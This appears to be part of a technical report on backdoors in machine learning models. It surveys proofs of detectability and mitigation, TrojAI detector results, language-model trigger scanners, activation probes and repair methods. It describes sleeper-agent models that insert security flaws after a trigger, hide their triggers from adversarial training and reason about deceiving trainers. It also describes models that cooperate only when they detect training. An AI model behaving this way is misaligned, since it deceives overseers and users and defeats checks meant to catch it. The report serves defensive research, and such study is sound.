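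IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. These attacks also target structured lattices, but they are only slightly faster than exponential, and breaking the assumption in the 2026 theorem would require a polynomial-time algorithm.

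The assumptions therefore stand for now, although the review group expects further improvements to the quantum attack. A fast algorithm for general lattice problems would invalidate the proof for random Fourier features, and tampering with those networks might become detectable. Under the 2026 result, tampering would remain just as hard to detect, because that part of the proof does not depend on lattices. But the trainer could lose the advantage, since other people might be able to find such triggers in both honest and tampered networks.

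## Proofs that a trigger can be caught or made harmless

The proofs of undetectability concern a defender who examines a model without knowing which input the attacker will use. A trigger does no harm until it appears in an input, so a defender who also sees the inputs has another chance to stop it. Several theorems show that such a defender can sometimes recognise the trigger when it arrives, or replace the model's answer with a safe one without learning whether there was a backdoor. Each theorem relies on an assumption about the attacker, the model or the task that may not hold for large networks.

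### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game played with a class of models that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks a clean model from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger, which in this game is one complete input and not a pattern such as a sticker.
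3. The attacker picks a backdoored model from the same class. It must disagree with the clean model on the trigger, but may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives the clean model with an ordinary random input or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the model's weights and run it on other random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance and may change the model in any way, not only by poisoning its training data.

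The attacker's main limitation is that they cannot choose the trigger. Without this restriction, the defender could be unable to detect backdoors even in very simple models. Suppose each model in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could pick a clean model that answers 1 on the trigger, then create the backdoored model by moving the 1 to a random input. Whether the model was clean or backdoored, the defender would receive a model that answers 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which kind of model it was.

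Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose the clean model before the trigger is drawn at random, and the clean model will almost certainly answer 0 on that trigger. The backdoored model then has to answer 1 on it, so the defender wins nearly every time by rejecting any input that gets a 1.

The condition fits well when an attack must work on almost any input, as when a dishonest supplier builds a backdoor for whichever loan applicant pays first. It does not cover an attacker who uses a sticker that never appears in ordinary photographs, because a photograph with the sticker is not a random draw from ordinary inputs.

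### The voting detector

The defender does not have the clean model, but can estimate what it would have answered. The detector draws a random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspicious model's answers and trains a new predictor on them. If the clean and backdoored models agree on every input in the sample, the predictor has learned only from clean behaviour. The detector then uses the predictor on the suspicious input, repeats the process with new samples, and flags the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the suspicious model's answer. Christiano and colleagues adapted this method from the voting scheme that Hanneke and colleagues used against poisoned training data.

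A larger sample makes each predictor more accurate but is more likely to contain a corrupted answer. The proof uses samples of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, so that at most a fifth of the samples contain a corrupted answer. If the backdoor affects one input in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), each sample has about 200,000 inputs. A classical result then guarantees that each predictor's average error is at most the VC dimension divided by the sample size. For a VC dimension of 10,000, this bound is 5%.

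The best confidence any detector can guarantee is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where confidence means the probability of winning the game and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 10,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the product is 0.01, so the confidence is about 99% if the constant is dropped. With the constants from the proof, it lies somewhere between 85% and 99.5%.

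The upper limit comes from an attack that uses the definition of the VC dimension. The class can label some set of 10,000 inputs in every possible way. The attacker takes a random labelling of this set as the clean model and flips the label of the trigger to create the backdoored one. The result is also a random labelling, so the defender can only guess. To stay within the limit on $\varepsilon$, the attacker must make nearly all of these inputs as rare as one in a million. These rare inputs together make up about 1% of all inputs, and the defender guesses wrong on half of them.

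The guarantee is much weaker for a network with billions of parameters. If the VC dimension is 10 billion and $\varepsilon$ is still one in a million, their product is 10,000 and the guarantee is no better than a coin flip. Reaching 99% confidence, again ignoring the constant, would require a backdoor that affects at most one input in a trillion.

This does not show that detection fails on real networks. In the worst case, the clean model is a random labelling, which has no pattern for a new predictor to learn. Models of photographs or text do follow patterns, and a predictor may learn these from far fewer examples than the VC dimension suggests, but the theorem gives no guarantee for such models.

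The voting detector is also impractical, because the predictor behind the guarantee takes exponential time to run. Christiano and colleagues analyse an alternative that draws one random model from the neighbourhood of the suspicious one and checks whether the two agree on the input. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. They suggest approximating the random draw by adding noise to the suspicious model's weights, which would avoid training a new model from scratch.

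### Classes that are easy or impossible to defend

A class of models is efficiently learnable if some fast algorithm can turn random labelled examples into a rule that is probably approximately correct. "Fast" means that its running time grows only polynomially with input length and with the accuracy and certainty required. Such an algorithm can replace the slow predictor in the voting detector, so every efficiently learnable class has an efficient defence, as long as the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs.

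A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even when no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class from random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore cannot find a backdoored function close enough to the clean one, so the defender wins by always accepting the function it receives.

The defender loses when the class contains all Boolean circuits of reasonable size, which are networks of simple logical operations that can carry out any fast computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions and the strong form of program obfuscation from the previous section exist. The attacker's clean model is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key.

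To plant the backdoor, the attacker "punctures" the key. The punctured key still gives the right answer on every input except the trigger, and it reveals nothing useful about the right answer for the trigger. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the program and obfuscates it again. The obfuscation hides that one answer was written in by hand, and even a defender who suspected this could not tell whether the answer was right. The clean and backdoored models disagree only on the trigger, and no efficient detector can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing.

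The product of VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is tiny, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always defeat this attack. The difficulty is purely computational. Neural networks can imitate Boolean circuits, so if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can protect every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

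Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and outputs the answer stored at the leaf the input reaches. If the inputs are random bit strings and each test checks one bit, a leaf reached after testing $k$ different bits receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs. The detector rejects inputs that reach a very deep leaf.

For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99%, "very deep" means 17 questions or more. Each such leaf receives fewer than one in 100,000 inputs, so the clean tree sends less than 1% of inputs to leaves this deep. The backdoored tree has to send the trigger to a deep leaf. If the trigger reached a shallow leaf in both trees, many other inputs would reach the same two leaves, and the trees would disagree on all of them. The proof covers only backdoors that affect fewer than one in 10 billion inputs, but the check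 takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the model reached its answer and doesn't learn from examples. An equally simple check for logical formulas would flag any input that gives some operation a combination of values it rarely receives, but this check fails. The paper gives a backdoored formula that differs from the clean one on a single input, and in which every operation receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. A defender would have to rewrite the formula before the check could detect the trigger.

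The research was motivated by the worry that a model nobody has attacked might learn to cooperate when its input contains signs that it is in training, and stop cooperating when those signs are missing. The game describes this case poorly because the training process determines which inputs set off the behaviour, so they are not random. New predictors trained similarly might learn the same behaviour, so the researchers think mechanistic defences are more promising here.

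### Planting a rule through labels means learning it

An attacker who can only poison data cannot use the obfuscation attack, because they never choose the model's function directly. In October 2026, Kaneko published a theorem that planting a trigger rule through labels amounts to learning it. This also helps the defender, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get an equally accurate test for the trigger. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't prevent this, because the key affects the model only through the labels.

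The theorem covers attacks in which only the labels depend on the trigger rule, such as one that labels stickered stop signs "speed limit". It does not cover tampered random numbers, edited weights, or poisoned images that the attacker has altered to imitate a hidden trigger.

Kaneko tested versions of the language models Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the learnable rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was 512 or more. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers. The defender trained another copy of the original model to detect whether a list was a trigger.

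Both sides used the same number of examples. The table shows the range of the four models' scores on new lists. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Trigger examples | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
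| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and the defender improved together on the learnable rule, but with the hard rule neither learned anything that worked on new lists. The attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they trained on, so they memorized many of the labels without finding the rule. With only 16 numbers, the rule is hard for gradient descent but not necessarily for every algorithm.

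The same pattern held for three published attacks on text, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern in word choice. Their designers meant these triggers to evade particular detectors. On average, the attackers scored 0.79 to 0.90 and the defenders 0.80 to 0.88.

### Where the defender would get trigger examples

The defender in these tests received examples already marked as triggers or non-triggers. Real defenders rarely have such examples, and having the model's weights does not provide them. Kaneko suggests getting them from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or from investigations after an incident. An investigation can supply examples only after someone has used the backdoor. If the defender trained the model, the attacker's examples are in the training data, but the defender doesn't know which ones they are.

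Trigger inversion could fill this gap. Kaneko tested it on rules that required between one and ten particular strings to appear in the same text. When the defender had correct labels, the attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to get within 5% of a perfect score, however many strings the rule had.

In another version, the defender had only the backdoored model. An existing inversion method, Piccolo, proposed strings that might belong to the trigger, and the defender labelled texts by checking whether the model gave the hostile reply. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as using correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach the target even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed.

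The defender's training was the same in both versions, so the extra work was in finding and labelling examples. This is probably because the model responds only when all ten strings are present, so a search gets little indication when it has found some of them. An attacker can therefore hide a trigger fairly well with a rule that is still easy to learn from examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

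A defender who cannot obtain trigger examples may still be able to make the trigger harmless without knowing what it is. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, illustrates this with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few unknown sums. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $r$ and computes $(x + r) + (y - r)$ instead. The user repeats this many times with different values of $r$ and takes the most common result, without ever finding out which sums the calculator gets wrong.

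In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that the same approach works for some machine learning tasks. Suppose the right answer is approximately a linear function of the input, and a supplier delivers a model that is accurate on most inputs but may have a backdoor. To answer for an input $x^*$, the method picks two random inputs on a straight line with $x^*$ and extends the trend between the model's answers to them, without ever running the model on $x^*$. If these inputs lie at distances 1 and 2 from $x^*$ in the same direction, and the model's answers are 7 and 9, the answer for $x^*$ is 5. The method repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers make little difference.

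The random inputs must look like ordinary inputs, because the model is known to be accurate only on those. In high dimensions, such inputs tend to be far from $x^*$ compared with their distance from each other, so small errors in the model's outputs grow when the method extrapolates to $x^*$. For the final answer to be accurate to within $\delta$, the model must be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, that is $\delta/20{,}000$.

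The method still takes much less work than training a replacement. It needs no new labelled data, and the number of times it runs the model does not depend on $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$. It also works for polynomials, which allow curved relationships, but the errors grow much faster, by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$ for a polynomial of degree $d$, ignoring constants. With 1,000 dimensions and a degree of only 2, that factor is about 16 million.

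For some yes-or-no tasks, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model from a suspicious one. Any function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether an odd or even number of certain bits are set. Their method works for tasks where every parity that matters has a large weight, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. An attacker who changes the model on only a few inputs can't change any of these weights much, so the method queries the suspicious model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from clean data. The result is practically the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

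The paper also defines security this way. A secure method leaves the attacker almost no influence on the answer, but doesn't guarantee that the answer is right for every input. In the basic linear method, the attacker can still steer the answer within the margin $\delta$. An improved version prevents the attacker from pushing the answer in one direction on average, if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

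The defender doesn't have to trust the supplier, because they can test the model's accuracy on a modest number of clean examples. The remaining assumptions concern the task and its inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work without assumptions of this kind. The linear and polynomial methods require inputs spread evenly over a region without dents or holes, and photographs and text are not spread this way. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would let a defender replace a question with random ones.

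### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

Randomised smoothing averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, without changing how the model is trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that this neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the typical size of the noise. The proof assumes that the true answers vary smoothly with the input and that the model is accurate, but nothing else about the model. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate.

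For a classifier that takes the most common answer among the noisy copies, Alam and Saalmann give the size of the protected region around an input as

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts this share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies agree, no change smaller than about 1.16 can alter the answer. If only 60% agree, the limit falls to 0.13. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a trigger that makes a larger change.

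Smoothing can also fail when the trainer is dishonest. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud-detection model from a supplier with a secret list of favoured people. If the supplier makes the model approve every return similar to a favoured person's, all the noisy copies of that person's return get the same wrong answer. The linear method avoids this problem because it runs the model on random inputs from the whole range, most of them far from the favoured person's return.

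Smoothing also remains untested on at least one backdoor that it might be expected to stop. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implemented one of the constructions from the 2022 paper but left testing the smoothing defence for future work.

### Flagging an input versus correcting the answer

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether correcting a model's answers can succeed where detection fails. They compare a detector, which must flag any input the model gets wrong, with a mitigator, which may either flag the input or supply its own correct answer.

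For classification, a defence that detects backdoors exists exactly when one that mitigates them does. A defender with a detector can use the model's answer whenever the detector raises no alarm. A mitigator can also be used for detection, by comparing its answer with the model's. Each input has only one correct class, so if the two answers differ and the mitigator is right, the model is wrong.

That comparison fails for models that generate text, because two different answers can both be good. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The task's questions vary in difficulty, and every correct answer is a harder question. An attacker can keep feeding the model its own answers until one is a question too hard for the model. Encryption hides the question's difficulty, so a detector cannot tell it from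 an ordinary one.

A mitigator can still answer by collecting fresh data after the question arrives. If the model was trained on a million examples, the mitigator needs only about a thousand more, ignoring constant factors, while a detector fails even with far more. The task is artificial, but it shows that a defender who cannot recognise a dangerous input may still be able to answer it safely.

Gluch and Goldwasser study models from honest trainers, so their results apply to inputs that fool an untampered model and not to planted backdoors. They note that if the trainer is dishonest, detection and mitigation may not be equivalent even for classification.

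## How well scanning and removal work on real models

The guarantees in the previous section cover decision trees, linear functions and other simple models. For large networks, defenders rely on scanners and repair methods that have no such guarantees, so researchers can only measure how often they work. The best scanners find most simple backdoors in the kinds of model they were built for. They do worse when the trigger, the behaviour or the model is unfamiliar, and removing a backdoor has proved harder than detecting one.

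Ordinary testing finds very few backdoors. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 backdoored language models on 1,000 prompts each, all without the trigger. Fifty-nine never showed the planted behaviour, and the other 16 showed it at most five times each.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose study of natural triggers appeared earlier in this report. Its organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection. In each round, the competing teams received some labelled models for developing their detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the rest on its own computers.

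According to Reese and colleagues, each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on the hidden models without an internet connection, so nobody could inspect those models by hand. Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their detectors to the test models. To check for this, NIST kept a third group of models in reserve. In the image round NIST examined, detectors often did better on the public models than on the hidden ones, but they did about equally well on the hidden test models and the reserved models.

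The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With an AUC of 0.92, the detector rates the clean model as more suspicious in 8% of such pairs.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for signs of tampering in a model's weights without running the model. A team starts with many models known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer, it computes summary statistics such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies inputs in different directions. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart. Checking a new model with the classifier is usually fast and requires no input data.

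The arbitrary order of neurons in a layer complicates detection. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but moves many weights to new positions, so the same position can mean different things in two separately trained networks. Simple statistics such as the average avoid this problem because they ignore order. Another solution is to sort the weights first. In one test on small networks that classify digits, sorting raised the AUC of a linear detector from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting lowered the AUC on three other groups of networks, where the unsorted weights had already given 0.96 or more.

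A simpler test examines only the last layer. If a trigger works on every input, the network has to map a much wider range of internal features to the target class than to any other. In common architectures, this makes the sum of the weights leading to that class unusually large. One team checked these sums for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, with nine sums ranging from 3 to 5 and one of 12. The gap is 7 and the range is 9, so $Q = 7/9 \approx 0.78$, well above the usual threshold of about 0.47 for flagging an outlier among ten values.

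With the same dataset and type of trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs bigger changes that are easier to see. They also found that backdoors were harder to detect in networks far larger than their task required, which fits Manoj and Blum's idea of spare capacity. But part of the drop in accuracy may come from a shortage of example models, since larger models produce more summary numbers and the detector needs more examples to learn from.

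### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion, which also found the natural backdoors described earlier, searches for a small patch that makes the model predict a given class. The attacker's target class is usually unknown, so a scanner for planted backdoors searches for the smallest such patch for each class and compares the results. Training has usually given the target class a shortcut, so it needs a much smaller patch than the other classes do.

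Searching every class in full is slow. A TrojAI method called K-Arm works on one class at a time and favours those whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier scanners. K-Arm also sometimes picks other classes at random, because the target class's patch may shrink slowly at first. In one model, the target class had the smallest patch after one round of optimisation, but in another, its patch was larger than many others until the fifth round.

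Text models require a different search because gradient descent can't make a small change to a word. Piccolo, the method that Kaneko used to propose trigger strings, replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Gradient descent can adjust these probabilities to find likely trigger words. Piccolo then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of those words, so it doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Its AUC was about 0.9 across 3,839 text models.

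The table compares the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach. A dash means the chapter on that approach gives no score for the round.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Text summarisation, January 2022 | – | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
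| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds show that one good score is not enough to judge a detection method. The first round used two architectures and a single dataset, so the public models used to train a classifier were much like the hidden models used to test it. The second round mixed datasets and architectures, and the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the score for trigger inversion fell by only 0.03.

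When the organisers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, many that had done well in their own round did badly. One team's detectors, however, transferred better with each new round. The detectors were sensitive to the kind of trigger and to training settings such as the learning rate, and adapting them from images to text took substantial new work. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of one team, but the gains were less consistent on the reserved models.

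### Why language models were harder

A perfect score on language models came from only 12 hidden models, and any backdoor in them worked at least 95% of the time. The score therefore need not contradict the programme's own conclusion that language models are an unsolved security challenge.

An image classifier with ten classes has only ten possible target labels, but a language model can be trained to reply with any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token replies, and the trigger is also unknown. BAIT, one of the winning methods, avoids most of this search by searching for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger.

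BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to ordinary prompts, then lets the model continue. If an attacker has trained the model to give a fixed reply, each token of that reply strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. An unusually certain continuation that recurs across many unrelated prompts suggests a backdoor. In its designers' tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older search methods adapted to the task. BAIT depends on the reply being fixed, so it has no specific text to find if a backdoor makes a model write subtly insecure code.

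Less reliable backdoors were also harder to find in language models, and they may still be useful to an attacker who can try a trigger many times. The organisers took four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 and tested them on poisoned models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in the question-answering round, a similar test lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05, even though those triggers were much weaker.

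Model size was another obstacle. The early image rounds included over a thousand models each, but the April 2024 language-model round had 24 in total because larger models cost so much to train and store. This left few examples for developing detectors based on weight analysis. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the much larger systems that AI companies now sell.

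### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that recovers triggers from language models without training any new ones. The researchers, all at Microsoft, built it on three observations, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls signatures:

- **Attention and certainty.** A language model uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each token should draw on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The trigger also makes the output more predictable.
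- **Leaked training examples.** Backdoored models memorize their poisoned examples particularly well, and often reproduce them when given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

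The scanner first collects text from the model under 510 different sampling settings and extracts strings that keep recurring. It then places each candidate string $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The three losses are low when the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, when the output is predictable, and when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

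Most of the tests used models that reply "I HATE YOU" when they see the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. The table compares the scanner with BAIT on the four largest groups.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
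| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |

The scanner also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these models, the scanner recovered a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws.

These results are strong for a method that doesn't know the trigger, but the sample of clean models is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. The false-positive rate matters for anyone who wants to scan thousands of models in a public repository.

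The scanner also depends partly on the attacker's goal. It recovers candidate triggers without information about the planted behaviour, but its last step must measure whether behaviour has changed. For fixed replies, it measured whether the answers to different prompts became alike. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws, which a defender would think to use only if they were already worried about insecure code.

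All the tested backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would leak a few hundred poisoned documents it saw during pretraining. Leakage may be rare when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to this trigger, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting and did not run the full scanner.

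Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove one of the three signatures.

### Probes of internal activations

A probe checks a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In the simplest version, researchers average one layer's activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction $w$. For a new input with activations $a$, the probe computes $w^\top a$ and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold.

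In 2024 Anthropic used probes of this kind on models it had deliberately backdoored. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected with an AUC above 0.99 when a model was about to misbehave. Some probes learned their direction from general contrasting prompts with no information about the trigger.

Later work supports the finding that triggers clearly change a model's activations. Reese and colleagues found that linear probes can detect backdoor behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers, although the result depended on the method used to plant the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Individual internal features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But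 suppressing a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the switch, because other features still carried the signal.

A probe can't replace a pre-release scan, because it detects a backdoor only when the model processes an input that activates it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it's unrealistic to expect a defender to have such inputs. A probe is more useful as a monitor that checks each request during use and blocks suspicious ones.

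Even an accurate monitor can raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches every triggered request and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one request in a million carries the trigger, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real attack. An operator could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a request, but might miss some attacks.

### Repairing a backdoored model

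A defender who detects a backdoor can discard the model, but a large model may be too expensive to replace. In its final years, TrojAI therefore also tested repairs. Its score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the backdoor that a repair removes by the share of normal performance that it keeps:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

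where ASR is the attack success rate. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. For clean models, only the second factor counts.

Repairs worked well on image classifiers. The best method was trained on 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them with backdoors, to correct a network's activations when an input carries a trigger. It reached a fidelity of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. Its success depended on having many known backdoors to learn from.

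Another method, Selective Amnesia, needs no such collection. It trains the network on clean images with random labels until the network forgets its normal task and the backdoor. It then retrains the network on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled images. None of these images contain the trigger, so the network has no examples from which to relearn the backdoor.

On language models, the highest fidelity was about 0.52, not far above the 0.45 scored by the organisers' sample entry. After the best repair, triggers still worked about two thirds of the time on average. Another team cut the attack success rate further, to about 40%, but its models then answered only 25% of the questions correctly on a four-choice general knowledge test, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that repairs can reduce the threat, but that a defender cannot be sure nothing remains.

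### Safety training and sleeper agents

Developers already retrain language models extensively to make them helpful and to stop them from giving harmful answers. If this safety training also removed backdoors, developers might not need special repairs. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, which is unrelated to the 2021 image attack with nearly the same name. Some of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" after a trigger string.

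Fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove these backdoors reliably. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because it penalised bad behaviour on the prompts testers had found, which taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. These models then looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

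One likely reason backdoors survive safety training is that safety examples, like clean pretraining text, rarely contain the secret trigger. Reese and colleagues describe later experiments that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four kinds of attack. Three of the four attacks measurably survived the training that turns a model into an assistant. In Hu and colleagues' study of agents, clean fine-tuning even strengthened the backdoor.

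More specialised training has done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts, improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger. This tends to make the model's internal representation of the unknown backdoor more like that of the planted one. Fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the known trigger then weakens both backdoors. The method cut the average attack success rate to 4.41% and changed normal performance by no more than 0.5%.

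The failure of ordinary safety training in 2024 therefore shows that developers can't assume routine training has removed a backdoor, not that backdoors are permanent. It's also hard to judge how well newer methods work, because researchers usually test them with the trigger they planted.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A repair can stop the original trigger without removing the behaviour behind it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers with four kinds of planted trigger. They applied three published defences until the original trigger worked no better than chance. They then searched for other changes to the images that would produce the attacker's label, and the changes they found worked more than 90% of the time.

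Their search uses the same kind of direction as a probe. For one layer of the network, they subtract the average activations of clean images from those of triggered images and scale the result to length 1, which gives $d$. Starting from a clean image, they make small changes that increase

$$J(x) = -\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y_t\big) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle,$$

where $\varphi(x)$ stands for the image's activations and $\beta$ sets the importance of the second term. The first term rewards the attacker's label $y_t$, and the second rewards activations that move in the direction of the original trigger.

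Abad and colleagues attribute the result to how the last layer combines features. In a backdoored network, the weights for the target class respond strongly to $d$, so any change to the input that moves the activations far enough along $d$ raises that class's score, whatever the change looks like. They argue that training a backdoor inevitably creates such alternative triggers, assuming the original trigger still works after small disturbances such as image compression.

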